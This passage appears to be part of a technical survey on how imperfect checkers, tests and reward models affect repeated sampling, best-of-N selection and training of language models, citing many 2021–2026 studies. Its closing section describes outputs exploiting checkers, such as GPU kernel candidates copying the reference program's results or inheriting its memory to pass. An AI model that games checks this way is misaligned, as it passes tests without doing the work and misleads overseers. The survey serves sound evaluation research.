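| 2 | 8.5% | 6.1% | 42% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 3.9% | 58% |
| 4 | 1.6% | 2.5% | 62% |

The generator and the tests stay the same across attempts, but the mix of remaining problems changes. Most easy problems are answered on the first attempt, so hard problems go from 42% of all problems to 83% of those still unanswered.

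If a wrong program does as much harm as a correct one does good, the second attempt is worthwhile but the third is not. If it does twice as much harm, only the first attempt is worthwhile. If it does ten times as much, even the first attempt does more harm than good, so the best choice is not to use the model.

The best limit on the number of attempts varies between models. False positives rose sharply with more attempts for Llama-3.1-70B but slowly for the Code Llama and Command models, which could benefit from many more attempts when errors did little harm. Stroebl and colleagues found no intuitive explanation for the difference. They also had no data on how much harm a wrong program does in practice.

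### Wrong answers in training data

Developers often train models on outputs that passed a checker, and repeated sampling affects this data in the same way. In *Mining or Synthesis?*, Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied mathematics problems, where a solution can pass by reaching the reference answer through faulty reasoning. They grouped problems by the size of the smallest pool of attempts that contained both passing and failing solutions. Any smaller pools had contained only failures. Human experts and two language models then rechecked a sample of the passing solutions. The table gives the percentage that each judged wrong.

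| Judge | 2 attempts | 3–4 attempts | 5–8 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 28.0 | 35.0 | 49.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-32B | 11.8 | 18.4 | 24.4 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 6.7 | 9.5 | 12.6 |

The experts judged that about half of the solutions that first appeared after five to eight attempts were wrong. The language models found at most half as many errors, so developers who audit training data with such models could badly underestimate the error rate.

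Rao and colleagues explain the trend by working backwards from the pass rate to the solve rate, p. If a checker accepts every correct solution and a fraction f of wrong ones, the pass rate is p + (1 − p)f. If f is 10%, a pass rate of 50% suggests a solve rate of 44%, and an accepted solution has an 11% chance of being wrong. A pass rate of 20% suggests a solve rate of 11%, and the chance of error rises to 44%. A pass rate of 10% suggests that the model can't solve the problem at all, because false positives alone would produce that rate.

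These estimates are too confident, since even a model that can sometimes solve the problem might pass only once in ten attempts. Rao and colleagues therefore repeat the argument, initially assuming that every solve rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely. They prove that the expected chance of error still rises with each additional attempt needed.

They then tested the effect on direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of one passing and one failing solution. Larger pools yield more pairs, but the extra pairs come from harder problems, where passing solutions are more often wrong. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, increasing the pool from 2 to 16 solutions per problem tripled the number of pairs, but the average score on five mathematics tests fell from 21.7 to 20.7. For Qwen3-4B, the score rose from 56.7 to 57.8. When they trained the Llama model on 5,000 pairs at every pool size,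 its score stayed between 21.3 and 21.4. Larger pools lead to more wrong solutions being accepted, but these results don't show that they usually produce a worse model.

In another test, Rao and colleagues replaced 20% of the reference answers with 0. The search found solutions matching these false answers at a rate of 28.1% with pools of 16 and 4.3% with pools of 2. Yet after four rounds of training, the model trained with pools of 16 scored 19.1, while the one trained with pools of 2 scored 12.7. They attribute the lower score to a shortage of usable pairs.

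Their own method samples two solutions and, if both fail, has the model repair one using the reference answer. It keeps the repair only if the model reaches the same answer again from the reasoning alone. It matched false answers at a rate of 4.9% and scored 20.4.

Reinforcement learning can tolerate many random errors. If a checker rewards correct answers with probability τ and wrong ones with probability f, the average rewards for correct and wrong answers differ by τ − f, and learning slows as this difference shrinks. Gupta and Joshi describe a programming experiment in which the difference was 0.3. The model scored 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives, compared with 20.8 when the checker made no errors. False positives that a model can learn to trigger do much more damage than random ones.

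### Weak tests in software benchmarks

Each issue in SWE-bench Verified comes with tests from the pull request in which a developer submitted the code that fixed it. The developer wrote those tests to check that particular fix, so they can miss mistakes in other attempts.

*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao et al., 2026) gives an example from Django, a web framework. The issue required passing a database password through an environment variable, which must be text. The developer's fix converted the password to text first, but the tests only tried passwords that were already text. As a result, 25 patches without the conversion passed, although they failed when the password was a number.

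Tests can also miss effects elsewhere in a program. *Probe to Generate* (2026) describes another Django issue involving escape(), whose behaviour affects the URL-processing function urlize(). The tests checked only the output of escape(), so a patch that left out a necessary change in urlize() still passed.

Yu and colleagues used GPT-5 to strengthen the tests. It first wrote tests for code that was related to each fix but that the existing tests didn't run. It then wrote plausible but wrong patches that passed, and added tests to reject them. The new tests rejected 2,184 (19.8%) of the 11,041 passing patches from the 30 leading agents at the end of 2025. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, so only 79% of its passing patches passed the stronger tests. In a manual review of 100 rejected patches, 47 had logic errors and 35 were incomplete fixes.

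Harder problems don't necessarily have better tests. SWE-Bench Pro has longer tasks in several programming languages, but stronger tests lowered scores on a sample of 150 of them by an average of 16.5 points, compared with 14.6 on SWE-bench Verified.

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro are broken. OpenAI audited the benchmark after leading models' pass rate on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Human reviewers judged low test coverage to be the main fault in 9.4% of tasks, while a review led by AI agents put the figure at 4.1%. Other tasks had overly strict tests, missing requirements or misleading descriptions. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation to use the benchmark.

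### When more samples can repair a false rejection

Tests can also reject correct programs. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 runs. Of these tasks, 59.4% had serious faults in their tests or descriptions. In 35.5%, the tests required specific implementation details, and in 18.8% they checked for features that the description didn't mention.

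For example, one task was to make a tool read Python type hints. The tests imported a function called get_annotation, but the task description didn't mention that name, so a correct solution with any other function name failed.

If a checker has no false positives, false rejections only slow the search. The probability of success in N attempts is then 1 − (1 − τp)^N, where p is the probability that an attempt is correct and τ is the fraction of correct answers the checker accepts. If the checker accepts half of the correct answers to a problem, the search needs about twice as many attempts. For the type-hint task, if one correct solution in 200 used the required name, the search would need 200 times as many attempts.

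A checker's average true-positive rate isn't enough to predict whether more sampling will help. Suppose a checker accepts 90% of correct answers. If it rejects the other 10% at random, the chance that it rejects ten correct answers in a row is one in ten billion. But if it accepts every correct answer on 90% of problems and rejects every correct answer on the rest, the success rate can't exceed 90%, however many answers the model generates.

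Stroebl and colleagues considered false negatives a smaller problem than false positives because users can keep sampling, but they left open whether a checker might reject every correct solution to a real problem. The tests in the faulty SWE-bench tasks come close to doing so. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, but it may have relied on memory, since its reasoning on one task included a parameter that the tests required but the description did not mention.

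False negatives do more harm when the checker also has false positives, because rejecting a correct answer gives a wrong one another chance to pass. If the solve rate and false-positive rate are both 1%, lowering the true-positive rate from 100% to 50% lowers the precision ceiling from 50% to 34%. False negatives can be concentrated on problems where correct answers are rare. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier that had no access to reference answers and rejected 49.0% of correct responses to the hardest quarter of problems, but only 0.6% to the easiest quarter.

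### Answer matching, algebra and timeouts

Mathematics checkers often extract the final answer from a solution and compare it with a reference. A strict text comparison would reject 0.5 when the reference is 1/2, so most checkers also apply rules for converting between formats. According to Gupta and Joshi, these checkers rarely accept a wrong answer, but they accept only 86% to 93% of correct ones on average. They do worse when answers are less structured. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) found that one such checker accepted only 58% of correct answers to a broader set of questions.

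Small differences in a checker's settings can greatly change how many correct answers it rejects. Gupta and Joshi describe an audit that tested four configurations of widely used mathematics checkers on rewritten answers that were mathematically identical to the references. The configurations accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of these answers. In one configuration, spaces and punctuation caused 93% of the failures on formats it was supposed to handle.

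*TinyV* (2025) finds that false rejections are most often caused by differences in language, formatting and notation. Gupta and Joshi report that 38.5% of the 226,000 rejected responses in that study were correct. Drawing more samples helps if the model varies how it writes its answers. If it always writes 0.5 and the checker accepts only 1/2, every correct sample fails, so it is better to change the checker or ask the model for a particular format.

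Format rules aren't enough to check algebraic answers, because equal expressions can look very different. When Welleck and colleagues asked the integration network to integrate the constant −136, it returned x² − x(x + 130) + 2x. This simplifies to −128x instead of −136x, so the answer is wrong, but a program must do some algebra to detect the error. No algorithm can decide equality for every pair of expressions built from common functions, so a checker that rejects whatever it fails to simplify will reject some correct answers.

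A checker can instead compare the two expressions numerically at several points. This handles answers written in unfamiliar forms, but the checker must tolerate small differences due to rounding, which can let wrong answers pass. The audit of mathematics checkers found one that accepted answers off by one whenever the reference answer was 10,000 or more.

A checker that uses a correct method may still run out of time. Welleck and colleagues counted timeouts as correct. In a reranker, that would accept some wrong answers, while counting timeouts as failures rejects some right ones. More sampling can recover a rejected right answer if the model sometimes writes it in a form that is quicker to check. Otherwise, the checker needs more time or another method.

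When the candidate is itself a program, a timeout may mean the answer is wrong, because speed may be part of the task. Stroebl and colleagues gave each program one second or four times the reference program's running time, whichever was longer. One program passed the original tests but timed out on the larger inputs in the extended tests. It was wrong only if the user needed it to handle inputs of that size.

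### How strict should a checker be?

Adding tests can make a checker accept fewer wrong patches but reject more correct ones. Yu and colleagues found that, in 53 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks, their new tests required details specific to the developer's fix. They revised or removed those tests before calculating their main results. With all 53 tasks left out, the new tests still rejected 1,683 patches, or 15.2% of those that had previously passed.

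Yu and colleagues call 53 out of 500 tasks a false-negative rate of 10.6%. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) points out that this is the share of tasks with faulty new tests, not the share of correct patches that the tests reject. A faulty test might reject one unusual correct patch or nearly all correct patches.

How strict a check should be depends on the number of attempts. Iyengar studied a language model that estimates the probability that a software patch is correct. With one patch per issue, submitting every patch solved 32.5% of issues, while submitting only patches with an estimate of at least 0.5 solved 25.1%. The check could only lower the solve rate by rejecting correct patches, because there was no second attempt to replace a rejected one. Iyengar's planning method set no check for one patch, a lenient check for two, and a stricter one for four or more.

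Strictness also matters when experts review whatever the checker accepts. Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, calculate the average number of accepted candidates an expert must read for each valid one:

1 + f(1 − p)/(τp)

The expert reads s/a candidates per valid solution, which is the reciprocal of the precision ceiling. With τ = 1, f = 1% and p = 0.1%, that is about 11 candidates, compared with 1,000 without the checker.

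Overall accuracy is a poor way to choose a checker when valid candidates are rare. If only one candidate in a thousand is valid, a checker that rejects everything is 99.9% accurate but finds nothing. Nie and colleagues instead limit the share of valid candidates that a checker may reject, then choose the checker within that limit that rejects the most invalid ones.

One method asks a language model to propose specific errors in a solution, then checks separately whether each error is real and serious enough to invalidate it. On university competition problems, with false rejections limited to 5%, the method rejected 70.4% of invalid solutions, compared with 38.4% for a vote among repeated judgements by the same model. Training the model to judge proposed errors raised the method's rate to 89.6%.

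## Why can accuracy fall as a scorer ranks more candidates?

Best-of-N returns the candidate that a scorer rates highest. When the scores contain errors, a larger pool gives more wrong answers a chance to be scored too high by mistake. On some problems, one of these wrong answers eventually outscores every right one, so accuracy falls even though the pool contains more right answers than before. Choosing at random among the candidates a checker accepts avoids this decline, because accuracy on a given problem levels off at the precision ceiling.

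### The highest of many noisy scores

Suppose a scorer's ratings of wrong answers to one problem follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The highest score among ten wrong answers is 1.54 on average, rising to 2.51 among 100 and 3.24 among 1,000. Taking the maximum selects the answer with the largest scoring error, even though that answer is no better than the others. For large n, the highest score among n wrong answers averages roughly σ√(2 log n) above the mean, where σ is the standard deviation and log is the natural logarithm.

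If the pool also contains one right answer whose score averages 2, that answer will usually outscore every wrong answer when there are ten of them, but rarely when there are a thousand.

A larger pool usually contains more right answers too, and some of those also get lucky scores, so this upward bias alone doesn't make accuracy fall. If 10% of 1,000 candidates are right, the top score averages 4.5 among the 100 right answers and 3.2 among the 900 wrong ones. Accuracy falls only if the top wrong score rises faster than the top right score as the pool grows.

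### When wrong answers have more variable scores

Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, work out when accuracy falls as a scorer ranks more candidates. If the scores of right answers are normally distributed with mean μc and standard deviation σc, and those of wrong answers with mean μw and standard deviation σw, then the highest right and wrong scores in a large pool of N candidates are roughly μc + σc√(2 log N) and μw + σw√(2 log N). As the pool grows, the standard deviations come to matter more than the means.

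| Higher average score | More variable scores | Accuracy as the pool grows |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | Right answers | Rises towards 100% |
| Right answers | Wrong answers | Rises, then falls towards zero |
| Wrong answers | Right answers | Falls, then rises towards 100% |
| Wrong answers | Wrong answers | Falls towards zero |

Accuracy therefore rises and then falls when μc > μw and σw > σc. Setting the two maxima equal gives the pool size at which the top wrong score catches up:

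N* = exp((μc − μw)² / (2(σw − σc)²))

If the means differ by 1 and σc = 1, N* is about 7 when σw = 1.5 and about 3,000 when σw = 1.25. A small error in estimating the standard deviations can therefore change N* by a factor of hundreds. The formula also does not account for the proportion of right answers, and the crossover need not be exactly where accuracy peaks.

Going from one candidate to two improves accuracy if the scorer ranks a right answer above a wrong one more than half the time. A scorer can far exceed that rate and still fail in a large pool, where only the highest scores matter.

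Yano and colleagues extend the argument to other distributions by comparing the shapes of their upper tails. Even when right answers have the advantage in the tail, accuracy can improve slowly as N grows. With normally distributed scores, the error rate falls roughly as a power of N, whereas the chance that an exact checker finds no right answer falls exponentially.

### Choosing by threshold instead

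A scorer can also act as a checker that accepts every candidate above a minimum score. One case is the first example above, with wrong answers scoring 0 on average (σw = 1.5), right answers scoring 1 on average (σc = 1), and equal numbers of each.

| Minimum score | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accepted answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84% | 50% | 63% |
| 1 | 50% | 25% | 66% |
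| 2 | 16% | 9% | 63% |
| 3 | 2.3% | 2.3% | 50% |
| 4 | 0.1% | 0.4% | 26% |

Best-of-N accuracy on this problem rises from 50% with one candidate to about 65% with five, then falls to about 45% with 100 and 21% with 1,000. Choosing at random among candidates that score at least 1 reaches 66% by the tenth candidate and stays there.

Plotting the second column of the table against the third, for every possible threshold, gives the scorer's receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The strictest thresholds, which accept almost no candidates, lie near the origin. A threshold's precision depends on the slope of the line from the origin to its point on the curve. Best-of-N picks higher scores as N grows, so its accuracy comes to depend on the slope of the curve at the origin. Iyengar proves that this accuracy approaches the share of right answers among candidates at the very top of the score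 range.

The ROC curve can also be used to compare best-of-N with rejection sampling, which draws candidates until one scores above a threshold. If one candidate in N passes, rejection sampling takes N draws on average and always returns a candidate from the top 1/N of scores. Best-of-N also takes N draws, but when N is large, about 37% of pools contain no candidate that high, so it returns a lower-scoring one. This makes best-of-N less accurate if higher scores always mean a better chance of being right, but it can make best-of-N more accurate if the highest scores belong mostly to wrong answers. In the example above, rejection sampling is slightly more accurate at an average of five draws (66% against 65%) but less accurate at 100 (41% against 45%).

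In *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport*, Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues (2025) credit an earlier 2025 study with using the ROC curve to describe the trade-off between accuracy and computation. They add the generator's coverage to the analysis.

Real scorers differ in how reliable their highest scores are. Iyengar tested a score that combined many weaker verifiers, using pools of 4 to 64 answers from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. On MATH-500, returning the top-scoring answer was 86% to 93% accurate, compared with about 81% for choosing among answers that language model judges accepted. On GPQA, returning the top-scoring answer was only about 43% accurate, while calling a judge once per candidate gave 46% to 49%.

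### Early signs in mathematics and reward models

In an early study of verifiers for mathematics, *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) used a 6-billion-parameter model to rank solutions to grade-school problems. Accuracy improved up to 400 solutions per problem and then started to fall. The researchers suggested that ranking more solutions eventually turns up some that fool the verifier. They used 100 solutions for most tests because that gave most of the benefit.

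Gao, Schulman and Hilton (*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, 2022) studied the same effect for open-ended responses, which have no answer key. Measuring true quality over thousands of candidates would have required a huge number of human ratings, so they treated one reward model as the "gold standard" instead. They used it to label training data for other reward models, called proxies, and selected responses with the proxies. Raising the proxy score too far eventually lowered the gold score, which they named overoptimization.

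The gold score followed a predictable curve, with coefficients that changed smoothly with the proxy's size. Larger generators gained less from selection but showed a similar gap between proxy and gold scores. Reinforcement learning against the proxy produced the same kind of decline, although the model had to move further from its original behaviour than with best-of-N. The gold scores came from the model that supplied the proxy's training labels, so these results measure how far the proxy diverges from that model, which may differ from how far it diverges from human judgement.

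More training data for the proxy helps, but slowly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 preference comparisons and evaluated them on 8,192 responses per prompt. Each proxy's highest gold-score gain rose linearly with the square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons. Over that range, M grows 500-fold, but the square root of its logarithm grows by only 40%. The study also found that gold scores can depart from a normal distribution, particularly in the tails, so formulas that assume normal scores may be least reliable where best-of-N depends on them most.

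### Six reward models and 10,000 answers per problem

Yano and colleagues tested their theory on the samples that Brown and colleagues released, which include 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 problem-generator pairs. They scored the answers with six highly ranked reward models and simulated best-of-N by repeatedly drawing smaller pools from them.

Right answers usually had higher and less variable scores than wrong ones. When the reward model RAMO scored answers to grade-school problems, right answers averaged −2.8 with a variance of 0.49, while wrong ones averaged −4.0 with a variance of 1.4. Putting these averages into the crossover formula puts the crossover at about 22 candidates, though individual problems would differ. Across the data, 71% of cases met the condition for accuracy to rise and then fall.

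Simulations with normally distributed scores closely matched the predicted patterns and crossover points. Real scores fit the assumption of normality less well. On one set of competition problems, a normal distribution passed a goodness-of-fit test for 47% of RAMO's score sets for right answers, while a skewed distribution with heavier tails passed for 81%.

They then turned the formula into a rule for stopping early. The program fits two overlapping normal distributions to the scores so far and treats the one with the higher mean as the scores of right answers. If the distribution with the lower mean has the larger spread, the program estimates N*, stops drawing candidates once the pool reaches that size, and returns the highest-scoring one. It always draws at least 32 candidates, because the approximation works poorly in very small pools.

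The table gives percentage accuracy for four of the reward models. The last three columns cover only the problems where Yano and colleagues found the rise-and-fall pattern.

| Reward model | All, 32 answers | All, 8,192 answers | All, early stopping | Subset, 32 answers | Subset, 8,192 answers | Subset, early stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork Qwen3-1.7B | 32.6 | 37.3 | 37.3 | 15.8 | 3.7 | 7.9 |
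| Skywork Qwen3-4B | 33.1 | 37.5 | 37.6 | 25.2 | 17.9 | 20.0 |
| Skywork Qwen3-8B | 33.5 | 39.5 | 39.4 | 15.7 | 4.9 | 8.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B RM-RB2 | 31.5 | 34.3 | 35.0 | 19.0 | 5.7 | 11.6 |

Across all problems, accuracy kept rising up to 8,192 answers for every model in the table. Gains on some problems outweighed losses on others, and many problems that meet the condition for a fall may have crossovers beyond 8,192 answers. The researchers chose the problems in the subset because they show a steep decline, so the subset doesn't show how common such declines are.

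Early stopping recovered less than half of the lost accuracy on the subset and changed overall accuracy by less than one point. Its clearer benefit was avoiding the generation and scoring of 21% to 32% of the answers. The rule can also treat wrong answers as right ones. Wrong answers had the higher average score in 11% of cases, and in 1.4% of cases the rule could stop the search before accuracy recovered.

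### One beam search, two scorers

*More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* (Dalal, Hallak and colleagues, 2026) compared two scorers in the same beam search, which works on whole reasoning steps instead of tokens. With a width of k, the search extends each of k partial solutions in k ways, scores the k² candidates and keeps the best k. At width one, it generates a single solution with no selection.

One scorer was perplexity, which ranks text in the same order as average log-probability and so uses the generator's own likelihood as a noisy measure of quality. The other was a process reward model, trained to estimate whether each reasoning step is correct. The test used three generators, each with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and 5,975 questions in ten subjects, including mathematics, medicine and logic. The table gives average accuracy as a percentage.

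| Generator and scorer | Width 1 | Width 2 | Width 3 | Width 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, perplexity | 71.3 | 71.1 | 71.2 | 71.4 |
| Llama-3.1, perplexity | 59.7 | 58.4 | 58.5 | 54.3 |
| Mistral, perplexity | 42.4 | 42.0 | 41.0 | 38.5 |
| Qwen2.5, process reward model | 71.7 | 73.8 | 73.9 | 75.1 |
| Llama-3.1, process reward model | 59.2 | 63.4 | 64.7 | 65.4 |
| Mistral, process reward model | 42.3 | 50.8 | 47.9 | 51.2 |

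When candidates were ranked by perplexity, increasing the search width from one to four left Qwen2.5's accuracy unchanged and lowered Llama-3.1's by 5.4 points and Mistral's by 3.9. The same increase raised accuracy for all three generators, by 3.4 to 8.9 points, when the process reward model ranked the candidates.

The declines are uncertain. Llama-3.1's accuracy had a standard error of 1.3 points at width one and 3.4 at width four, so chance could account for much of its drop. These errors may overstate the uncertainty because they include differences between subjects that affect both widths. The evidence that perplexity did not improve accuracy is stronger, since none of the three generators gained more than 0.1 points at any width.

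Dalal and colleagues explain the contrast with a formula for the largest useful pool. They assume that one candidate is right, that its true quality exceeds that of the others by Δ, and that every score has the same noise σ. The highest of the n − 1 wrong scores gets a bonus of about σ√(2 log(n − 1)) from selection, while the single right answer gets none. The bonus equals the quality gap when

n = 1 + exp(Δ² / (2σ²))

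If Δ is much smaller than σ, the largest useful pool is about two candidates, which is too few for a beam of width two. If Δ is 2.33 times σ, the pool can grow to 16, enough for a width of four. The formula's exponent contains a square, so halving the noise can expand the useful pool from 8 candidates at Δ = 2σ to about 3,000 at Δ = 4σ.

Search can still be better than no search in pools larger than the formula's limit. The formula assumes exactly one right answer in a pool of any size, so a random pick from n candidates would succeed only 1/n of the time, and a scorer with any real information does better. At Δ = 0.5σ, for example, the largest useful pool is two, but in a pool of four the scorer still picks the right candidate about 39% of the time, compared with 25% for a random pick. If each candidate has a fixed chance of being right, as Yano and colleagues assume, accuracy with equal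 noise keeps rising as the pool grows. A real fall in accuracy when ranking by perplexity would therefore need another cause, such as higher or more variable scores for wrong steps.

Dalal and colleagues did not measure Δ or σ either. They inferred the useful width from the accuracy results, which agree with the formula but don't test its numbers. They also did not find the point where the process reward model stops helping, because a width of four already took about a week of computation for each subject and run.

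Their examples show that two candidates' scores can be very close. In one biology problem, a wrong path ranked above a right one with a perplexity score of −3.0405 against −3.0496. Across 2,770 selections in that subject, the top two scores were less than 0.1 apart in 44% of cases. In 25 problems that the single sample solved and the wide beam missed, the wide beam's wrong answers scored higher than the single sample's right ones. This is weak evidence of a bad scorer, because a search that keeps the highest-scoring candidates tends to finish with a higher score whether its answer is right or wrong.

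### Search that removes every right path

A scorer used during a search permanently discards the partial solutions it rejects, whereas ranking finished answers leaves the whole pool intact. If the scorer has a 90% chance of keeping at least one promising path at each of ten steps, such a path survives to the end only 35% of the time.

Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, measured this loss by comparing verifier-guided beam search with independent sampling, using Mistral 7B and DeepSeekMath 7B as generators. They measured coverage, which doesn't depend on how the final answer is chosen. They used two types of scorer, one that estimated the chance that a partial solution would lead to the right answer and one that was a process reward model.

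On grade-school problems, search guided by the process reward model was more than 20 points ahead of ordinary sampling with one finished solution. With 16 solutions, it was behind, and with 32 it trailed by about 5 points. On competition problems, search with the other scorer lost its lead at four solutions and trailed by about 20 points at 32. Search's coverage still rose with more finished solutions, but more slowly than sampling's. When the researchers kept eight paths and scored more candidates per step, however, coverage did not improve and sometimes fell.

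Search had an advantage in this comparison because it generated eight partial candidates for every path it kept. At 32 solutions, the gap between search and sampling was widest on hard problems, where search should help most. For DeepSeekMath with the first type of scorer, search trailed sampling by 3.1 points on the easiest competition problems and 23.9 on the hardest. Excluding the hardest level from the scorer's training widened the gap on that level to 32.8 points.

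To find the cause, Yu, Li and Wang completed each partial solution several times and called it valid if any completion reached the right answer. In 77% to 89% of failed searches, the generator produced valid paths at every step, but the scorer discarded all of them at some point. In the remaining failures, the generator produced no valid path at some step. The scorer most often discarded all the valid paths when they were rare. A completion can reach the right answer by luck or by correcting an earlier mistake, so some of the discarded paths may have been poor.

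### When a translation metric improves more than the translation

Translation systems can use a learned quality metric in two ways. Some metrics score a candidate against the source sentence alone, and the system returns the candidate with the highest score. Others compare two translations, so they can serve as the similarity measure in minimum Bayes risk decoding. Either way, the system may select translations that the metric overrates, and evaluating them with the same metric would count its errors as improvements.

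*Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (2024) checked this with human raters, using translations from Google's Gemini. The raters judged that selecting with a combination of metrics improved on greedy decoding, while selecting with a single metric generally did not. In one example, two metrics scored a translation that wrongly described an item as out of stock above the alternatives, both when choosing the output and when evaluating it, while other metrics gave it a lower score.

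The study found that evaluating with metrics that had no role in selection didn't fully solve the problem. These metrics still overstated the gains, which could happen if learned metrics share some errors. Earlier human evaluations had found benefits from selecting with a single metric, so the result may depend on the translation system and languages. Greedy translations in this study already scored better than the human references in every language pair, which left less room for improvement.

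### Is the scorer really selecting?

A capable model used as a scorer may solve the problem itself and pick the matching candidate, so a gain from reranking doesn't prove that it can recognise a right answer among the candidates. A model that works this way gains nothing from a larger pool. In *Selecting or Solving?* (2026), the same model also answers the same questions without seeing the candidates, to distinguish selecting from solving.

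The study used multiple-choice questions about long videos, and Qwen3.5-27B generated eight candidate answers for each. On the TempCompass test, the model Muse Spark 1.1 chose the right answer 87.2% of the time, 7.9 points better than a majority vote over the candidates. But it scored about one point higher when it answered without seeing them, so the apparent gain from selection came entirely from adding a stronger solver.

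A weak model can show the opposite pattern. On Video-Holmes, a harder test, Phi-3.5-Vision was right 32.5% of the time by itself and 51.8% when choosing among candidates, which was still 7.1 points below the majority vote. Reporting only the improvement over its own answers would make it look like an excellent verifier.

A second control gives credit only when the chosen answer is in the candidate pool. Without it, a model can ignore the candidates, name another option and still get credit for selecting correctly. GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest verifier tested, scored 62.0% on Video-Holmes under ordinary scoring, versus 58.9% for the vote. The study's best margin on that test was no longer statistically reliable under the stricter rule after correction for multiple comparisons.

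Weak verifiers may also be influenced by the order of the options. On EgoSchema, another video test, Phi-3.5-Vision chose option A up to 8 percentage points more often than A was correct. The stronger verifiers stayed within 1.4 points. The bias was significant only when Phi-3.5-Vision replied with a bare letter instead of the requested format.

Surface features can also explain a gain. Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, trained a small classifier on a 2.6-billion-parameter model's internal activations to choose among four finished answers to logic questions. On the 39 test questions that had both right and wrong answers, the classifier chose correctly 34 times, compared with an expected 23 for random choice. A selector that saw only surface features, such as the answer's length and whether it had a final-answer line, chose correctly 35 times. For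 26 of the 39 questions, every answer with a readable conclusion was correct, so avoiding answers without one guaranteed a correct choice.

Kirin then built pools in which all four answers were readable. The classifier chose correctly on 27 of 32 questions and the surface-feature selector on 24, while random choice would have averaged 20.7. The classifier may have used more than surface features, but with so few questions, its three-question lead could be due to chance.

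### How much softer selection and other remedies help

One remedy is to rely less on the single highest score. Cobbe and colleagues chose the final answer by a vote among the top-ranked solutions, so that one wrong solution with a high score couldn't decide the result alone. With 100 solutions, a vote among the top three to five worked best. A larger vote would include more solutions that the verifier rated poorly.

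A search can choose which paths to keep by random sampling, with higher-scoring paths more likely to be kept. Yu, Li and Wang tested this with DeepSeekMath and measured how often at least one valid path survived a selection step. Sampling raised this rate by 1.6 to 2.0 points on grade-school problems, 2.8 to 6.1 on competition problems, and 5.3 to 11.8 on problems of a difficulty missing from training. Stronger randomness helped more on the harder problems, where the scorer was less reliable. These gains are for individual steps, and the study did not report how much they improved the final answers.

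Another option is to finish each partial solution once and score the complete version. Using that score alone improved the same measure by 1.7 to 6.0 points. Blending it with the original score helped less and slightly lowered the result on competition problems. Scoring complete versions also takes more computation, because the generator has to finish every path before the program can discard any.

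Asking more judges helps only if their mistakes differ. Iyengar compared one call to a randomly chosen language model judge with a majority vote over nine calls. On GPQA, the majority vote raised accuracy by 1.2 points with four candidates and by 4.8 points with 64. On MATH-500, it changed accuracy by between −0.3 and +0.1 points. Many wrong answers there were accepted by most of the judges, so the majority vote accepted 53.4% of wrong answers, up from 50.7% with one call.

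Dalal and colleagues propose estimating the upward bias in the highest score and subtracting it, but they haven't tested this. Subtracting the same amount from every candidate's score in a pool wouldn't change the ranking. The correction could still help when comparing the winner of a large search with an answer from a smaller one, because the larger search's score is more inflated.

They also suggest a low-compute trial on labelled problems, in which a search of width two has to beat a single sample before anyone runs a wider one. This can identify a scorer that is useless from the start, but it can't rule out a fall in accuracy as the pool grows, because accuracy in the smallest pools depends on average scores and accuracy in the largest depends on the upper tails of the score distributions. Anyone planning to rank a thousand candidates needs to test the scorer on pools of about that size.

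## How do outputs come to exploit the checker?

An output exploits a checker if it passes because of how the checker works, without doing what the user wanted. Exploits are usually uncommon among ordinary samples, so choosing from a small pool rarely returns one. They can become common when developers train a model against the checker, or when an agent can read and edit its own tests.

### Accidents and exploits

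An exploit passes by relying on something in the checker itself, whereas many wrong programs pass weak tests by accident. For example, the function that turned 2.5 into 2 passed because its tests contained only whole numbers.

KernelBench, a benchmark for programs that run on graphics processors (GPUs), gives each candidate random inputs and compares its results with those of a reference program. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) describes a candidate that passed because the tests didn't expose its threading error. A candidate could also pass by retrieving the reference program's results instead of computing its own, because KernelBench ran the reference program just before the candidate. Such a candidate is useless wherever there is no reference to copy, while a program with a threading error may still work most of the time.

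A model can exploit a checker without intending to. *Kevin* (2025), a paper on a model trained to write GPU programs, reports that a candidate program could inherit the memory where the reference program had left its results. A candidate that computed only part of its output could then pass, because the rest of the memory already held the right values. Training would reward such a program even if the model had no information about the flaw. The *Background* on cheating in AI evaluations from NIST, the US standards agency, likewise defines cheating by the evaluator's intent, regardless of what the model understood.

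### The specification gap

An exact checker can still accept an output the user didn't want, because it tests a written specification that may differ from what the user wants. This difference is the specification gap. For example, Lean's kernel, its core checker, confirms that a proof establishes a formal statement, but it can't confirm that the statement matches the original problem. In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) looked for such mismatches in five widely used sets of Lean problems.

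Some errors in the formal statements came from Lean's conventions. Subtraction of natural numbers can't go below zero in Lean, so 2 − 3 equals 0. This makes "a − b is never negative" trivially true for natural numbers, though it is false for integers. Other formal statements left out part of the problem. One problem asked for a proof of an inequality and the cases where the two sides are equal, but the Lean version kept only the inequality.

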